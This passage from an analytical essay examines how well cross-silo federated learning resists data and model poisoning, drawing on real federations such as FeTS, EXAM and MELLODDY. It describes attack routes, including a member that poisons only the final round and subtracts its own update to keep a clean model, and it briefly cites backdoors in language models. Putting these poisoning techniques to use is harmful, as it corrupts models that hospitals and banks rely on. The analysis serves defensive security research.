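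For cross-silo training, Xie and colleagues certify individual records instead. Each silo clips every record's gradient and adds noise during local training. With ten silos and the same task of telling 0s from 1s, the largest certificate covered about 12 poisoned records. A single compromised user who supplies 100 records would exceed that limit, and the language-model backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied needed about 250 poisoned documents. The certified number is small partly because the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of changed records. Changing $k$ records multiplies the permitted change in probability by $e^{k\varepsilon}$ instead of $e^{\varepsilon}$, a factor of about 75 for $k = 12$ and $\varepsilon = 0.36$.

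This certificate also assumes that every silo clips its gradients and adds the noise. It covers an intruder who alters records in an otherwise honest hospital, but not a hospital that sends whatever update it likes.

Both kinds of certificate are about average confidence over many training runs, so computing them requires training the model repeatedly. Xie and colleagues trained their model 1,000 times to estimate certified accuracy. Each additional run uses the private data again and weakens the overall privacy guarantee. A hospital group with barely enough resources to train its model once could not offer its patients a certified prediction.

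### Updates the server cannot read

To clip updates, the server must measure each one, but an update can leak information about the records it was computed from. Some federations therefore encrypt the updates so that the server learns only their sum. An enormous sum would show that something had gone wrong, but not which silo was responsible, and a moderate distortion would not stand out. Rules such as Krum have the same problem because they compare individual updates with one another.

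The silos could clip their own updates before encrypting them, but a malicious silo would skip that step. The federation would need each silo to prove cryptographically that its update is short enough, or a way to calculate lengths from the encrypted updates. Either option adds computation to every round, and the amount grows with the number of parameters.

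## How many silos real federations have and how secure they are

The dilution claim holds only if real federations have enough honest silos to outweigh a compromised one, and if attackers cannot take over a silo and write its updates. Plain averaging has no defence against updates written by an attacker. Published descriptions of real federations settle the first condition fairly well but the second only in part.

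### Seven federations

Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. Their project, FeTS (Federated Tumor Segmentation), used data from 71 sites on six continents, but the server averaged updates from only 50 silos. Forty-nine sites trained on their own data, public scans from another 16 formed one pooled silo, and the remaining six sites supplied only test data.

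In EXAM, 20 institutions trained a model to predict how much oxygen a COVID-19 patient would need (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, 2021). In MELLODDY, ten drug companies worked together to predict the effects of molecules (*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, 2022).

More recent federations are smaller than FeTS. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran trials with 13 financial institutions. One trial used federated learning to find fraudulent payments, but Swift does not say how many of the 13 took part. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* reports that FAITE, a project on antibodies and other biologic drugs, is running a pilot with five companies. Dana-Farber announced the Cancer AI Alliance with three other American cancer centres: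 Fred Hutch, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. Fred Hutch (2026) reports that its researchers are now testing whether the platform speeds up their work. Pati and colleagues mention an early federation of five sites that classified breast images.

The last column of the table gives the honest silos' loss when one silo is poisoned, as a multiple of the loss with 50 silos. The values come from the parabola model with equal weights.

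| Federation | Silos | One silo's equal share | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeTS, brain tumours | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| EXAM, COVID-19 | 20 | 5% | 6 |
| Swift trials, payment fraud | up to 13 | at least 7.7% | at least 15 |
| MELLODDY, drug discovery | 10 | 10% | 25 |
| FAITE pilot, biologic drugs | 5 | 20% | 100 |
| Breast images | 5 | 20% | 100 |
| Cancer AI Alliance | 4 | 25% | 156 |

Only FeTS has as many silos as the experiment by Shejwalkar et al., and the median number of silos is ten. An ordinary federation is probably smaller, since big projects get more attention. Flores et al. and Pati et al. each described their federation as the largest in healthcare up to that time.

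### Many silos or many users, but not both

The claim also requires very large numbers of honest users in each silo, a condition the Cancer AI Alliance easily meets. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer AI Alliance debuts cancer research platform* reports that the alliance's first eight projects use data from more than a million patients, or about 250,000 per centre on average.

FeTS had 49 training sites but only 5,493 patients' scans, an average of 112 per site, because glioblastoma is rare. A single altered case is 0.9% of an average site's data, nine times the 0.1% of users that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning. EXAM is in between, with 16,148 cases at 20 institutions. One case is 0.12% of an average institution's data, so altering even one case per hospital would exceed the 0.1% limit.

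Large federations tend to have small silos because hospitals form them when no hospital has enough patients of its own, whereas four big cancer centres can do useful work without recruiting dozens of partners. A federation can therefore dilute bad records within a silo without diluting a bad silo, or the reverse. In the alliance, a few bad patient records would have little weight, but one bad centre would contribute a quarter of the average under equal weights. In FeTS, one bad site has little weight, but a clerk could corrupt a large part of that site's data in an afternoon.

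### The largest member

FeTS, EXAM and MELLODDY all weighted each silo's update by the size of its dataset, and none filtered out bad updates. MELLODDY's software could also make the companies' contributions more equal, but the partners found that weighting every data point equally produced a better model.

Pati and colleagues report that the four largest sites had more than 200 cases each and together held about 33% of the data, so the largest had at least 8% and at most about a quarter. If it had 8%, it carried the same weight as one silo in a federation of 12 equal silos. In the parabola model, poisoning it would then cause about 17 times the loss it would cause with an equal share of 2%.

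Its real influence may have been greater. Every site made one pass through its data per round, so a site with more cases also took more training steps, and its size counted twice. If the four largest sites were equal in size, and the other 46 were equal to one another, each large site could have had up to 18% of the influence. This is the upper limit for very small training steps, and a neural network may not reach it.

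The 20 institutions in EXAM also made one pass over their data per round, and their updates were weighted by dataset size, so the same reasoning applies to them. Some institutions missed rounds, although silos are usually described as clients that never drop out. Slow or interrupted connections sometimes kept an institution's update out of the average, which gave the others more weight.

The institutions also differed in how sick their patients were. One had only patients who needed no extra oxygen, and another had mostly mild cases. The severe cases came from the remaining silos, so a compromised silo with many severe cases would have had a larger share of the severe cases than of the whole dataset.

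### Silos that can fail together

Dilution also assumes that when one silo is poisoned, the others stay clean. Five of EXAM's 20 silos were hospitals in one group, Mass General Brigham in Boston, so the 20 silos had only 16 owners. For an earlier version of the model, the group had extracted patient records from a data warehouse and an image archive. If the five hospitals drew on the same systems again, an intruder who altered records there could have poisoned a quarter of the silos at once.

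The group's data also reached the other silos without passing through the average. An institution that had no values at all for a measurement, such as a particular blood test, filled the gap with the mean from the Mass General Brigham hospitals. All the institutions then rescaled their measurements using the mean and spread of those hospitals' data. A few absurd values in those records could have distorted the inputs of all 20 silos. Adding more honest silos would not have helped, since they would have applied the same wrong numbers.

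FeTS had a similar weak point in its software. To save radiologists' time, the organisers provided a tool that outlined each tumour automatically, and experts at each site were supposed to correct the outline by hand. In a survey after the project, 86% of responding sites said they had made their labels with this tool or one of two others. A fault in a popular tool could have put the same error into many silos' labels. Averaging does not remove an error that all the updates share, so the manual corrections were the main protection.

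Shared software is easier to inspect than fifty hospitals' records, though. The sites' security teams could inspect the FeTS code. In MELLODDY, an outside firm audited the whole platform, each company's experts reviewed the code, and at least three companies had to check every later change for security problems. These reviews protect members against a corrupted platform, but they do much less to stop a corrupted member from contributing poisoned data, because they do not cover the accuracy of anyone's data.

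### Bad labels at Site 48

FeTS also had a silo with bad data. One hospital, Site 48, trained on scans with wrongly drawn tumour outlines. This was an error, not an attack, but the effect on training is the same in kind because the site followed the procedure and sent updates computed from wrong labels.

The organisers watched the model's scores during training and caught the problems that noticeably lowered the overall score. They found the errors at Site 48 only after all 73 rounds of training, when they looked for sites where the model scored unusually badly. They inspected the scores manually, and Pati and colleagues recommend automatic alerts for future federations.

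The average score across all sites kept improving despite the bad labels. Pati and colleagues conclude that the federation was robust to such errors and suggest that Site 48 did little harm because it had only 46 cases. This is consistent with dilution, but the test was easy because the site had only 0.8% of the weight, less than half an equal share. Its influence could have been as low as 0.2% if we account for its fewer training steps. The errors were also accidental, and an attacker would choose more harmful ones.

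Nobody directly measured how much Site 48's bad labels hurt the model, because that would have required training it again without that site. Pati and colleagues say it remains unknown how much better the result would have been. The rising curve shows that the model was still learning, but it might have scored slightly higher without the bad labels.

FeTS might have lost very little performance by excluding doubtful sites. An earlier version of the model used 2,471 cases and the final one used 6,314, but the difference in their performance on test data from outside the federation was not statistically significant. A federation that has reached this point can exclude a silo whose labels look wrong without losing much performance, even if the labels turn out to be correct. A federation of four members, or one in which a single hospital has most of the cases of some disease, could lose more by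 excluding a silo.

### How hard it is to take over a silo

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider lasting control of a silo impractical and regard known data breaches as brief thefts. They give no figures for how often intruders get into banks and hospitals or how long they stay. For the breaches, they cite three news stories about huge collections of stolen passwords, but password leaks are poor evidence of how long an intruder stayed, and a stolen password can be the start of a longer intrusion. Their argument that taking over a silo is much harder than stealing from one may still be right, but it rests on plausibility.

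The attacker may not need to remain hidden for months. In MELLODDY's third year, one pass through the data took between 1.7 and 12.9 hours, and a model typically needed about 20 passes, so training took between about a day and a half and eleven days. An intruder would still have to be in place at the right time, which is a real obstacle. Someone who only wanted to alter records could leave before training began.

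The target may also be smaller than a whole hospital. In the FeTS survey, 88% of sites said they had trained on a dedicated workstation. An attacker who controlled that computer could have sent any update without breaking into the hospital's main systems. The workstation was still inside the hospital's network, and the sites' information security officers had questioned the organisers before agreeing to take part. But a hospital that maintains its central systems professionally may not take the same care of a computer in a research lab.

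FeTS protected the server well by encrypting all traffic and running the averaging on hardware whose contents even the computer's operator cannot easily read or alter. This protects the average from tampering, but a harmful update from an accepted member still goes into it like any other. Similar hardware at each site could prove that the site had run the correct training program. That would stop model poisoning but not data poisoning, because a correct program can still train on false records.

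The organisers relied on personal contact to admit sites. They describe the federation as a network of trusted sites and list poisoned updates among the remaining threats. That level of trust is reasonable among colleagues who know one another, and it protects against impostors, but it does not protect against an intruder who uses a trusted colleague's computer.

### More silos, more ways in

A large federation also gives attackers more places to break in. If each silo independently has the same small probability $p$ of being taken over during a project, the probability that at least one of $N$ silos is taken over is $1-(1-p)^N$. The values of $p$ below are only illustrations.

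| Chance of a takeover per silo | 4 silos | 10 silos | 50 silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 40.1% | 92.3% |

An attacker who can write a silo's update needs only one silo under plain averaging, however many honest silos there are. Adding members therefore makes the federation less safe. If each silo has a 1% chance of being compromised in this way, a federation of 50 is about ten times as likely to suffer such an attack as a federation of four.

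Data poisoning gives a different result, because a larger federation dilutes each poisoned silo more. In the parabola model with equal weights, the honest silos' expected loss is proportional to

$$p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}.$$

At $p = 1\%$, the expected loss with 50 silos is about a ninth of the loss with four. This reduction is much smaller than the factor of 156 in the first table, which assumed exactly one poisoned silo in both federations, whereas a larger federation will have more of them on average.

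The chance of a break-in varies between real silos. FeTS included both community hospitals and major cancer centres with their own computing laboratories, and it chose members that had suitable data and approval from their ethics boards. An attacker would look for the least protected member. Weighting updates by dataset size helps if that member is small, as long as the server also limits the length of each update.

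### Members with a motive

A member of the federation can poison the model without breaking in. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company could gain an advantage by slightly reducing the accuracy of a competitor's service. But competitors in a cross-silo federation train the same model, so a member that damages it also harms itself.

MELLODDY's security analysis considers only members that follow the procedure but try to learn one another's secrets. It leaves out poisoning because, according to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, members have no real incentive to poison the model as long as they need a good one. The paper cites earlier work in which manipulated training data could reduce the malicious party's own accuracy more than everyone else's.

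The deterrent is weaker the less an attacker gains from the shared model. MELLODDY's federated models were typically 4% better at classifying molecules than the models each company trained alone, and 2% better at estimating numerical values. Each company also kept its own models and could choose the better one for every task. A company that ruined the shared model would therefore lose only a small improvement, as would its rivals. Honest members that noticed an untargeted attack could also go back to their own models, so they would lose the benefit of the federation but be no worse off than before they joined.

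A dishonest member might avoid even that loss. The final model is the previous one plus the weighted sum of the last updates:

$$\theta_T = \theta_{T-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\Delta_i .$$

The attacker knows its own update $\Delta_a$ and its weight $w_a$. If it behaves honestly until the last round and poisons only that one, it can subtract $w_a\Delta_a$ from the result and keep a clean model, while everyone else receives the poisoned one. The subtraction is exact only for the last round, because earlier poison changes the honest silos' later updates in ways the attacker cannot fully undo. The attacker must also know which round is the last.

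MELLODDY's encryption would have made such an attack hard to trace. The server could read neither the individual updates nor their sum, and the companies could decrypt only the sum. In the last phase of each yearly run, the companies also trained on all their data, leaving none for testing. A ruined model would still have been obvious, because it would have failed even on molecules it had trained on, but a small loss of accuracy would have been very hard to detect.

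The incentive argument applies to companies, not to their employees. An employee with a grudge, or one paid by a competitor, does not need a good model. MELLODDY reduced this risk by giving only one designated contact at each company access to that company's part of the platform. The rule also kept outsiders from inspecting a company's installation when something went wrong.

Members may also have reasons to submit bad data without intending harm. Huang and colleagues describe schemes that pay each organisation according to how many data points it contributes, so an organisation can earn more by adding duplicates or carelessly labelled records. Paying for quality would remove this temptation. One way to measure quality is to retrain the model without each member in turn and see how much accuracy changes, which would also answer the question about Site 48. For FeTS, that would have required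 50 more training runs. Encrypted updates make it harder to measure contributions with methods that need less computation.

### What a lack of reports would mean

An attack becomes public only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack and reports it. If federations noticed one attack in ten and disclosed half of those, twenty attacks would produce one public report on average, with a 36% chance of none. These rates are invented, but FeTS gives some reason to think that the real detection rate is low. Its organisers wanted to find bad data, had the sites' cooperation and faced nobody trying to hide it, yet they did not find the errors at Site 48 until training was over.

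Scores from the silos are also a weak way to detect a deliberate attack. In EXAM, each institution tested the shared model on its own patients, and the server chose the version with the best average reported score. A hospital whose records had been altered would unknowingly test the model against wrong answers, and an attacker who controlled a hospital could report any score. The server had no patient data of its own with which to check the scores.

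A lack of reports would be better evidence against crude sabotage. An attacker who sends enormous updates produces a useless model, and the members would notice within a round or two. But they might blame a software fault, and a hospital or bank that found an intruder might prefer not to publicise it.

Attackers have also had little to gain so far. Swift trained its fraud model on ten million artificial transactions, so no customer could have added false ones and no criminal would have profited from a weaker model. Swift plans to use real transactions in the next phase, which would give criminals a direct reason to teach the model that certain payments are harmless. Some of them would already be customers of the banks that train it.
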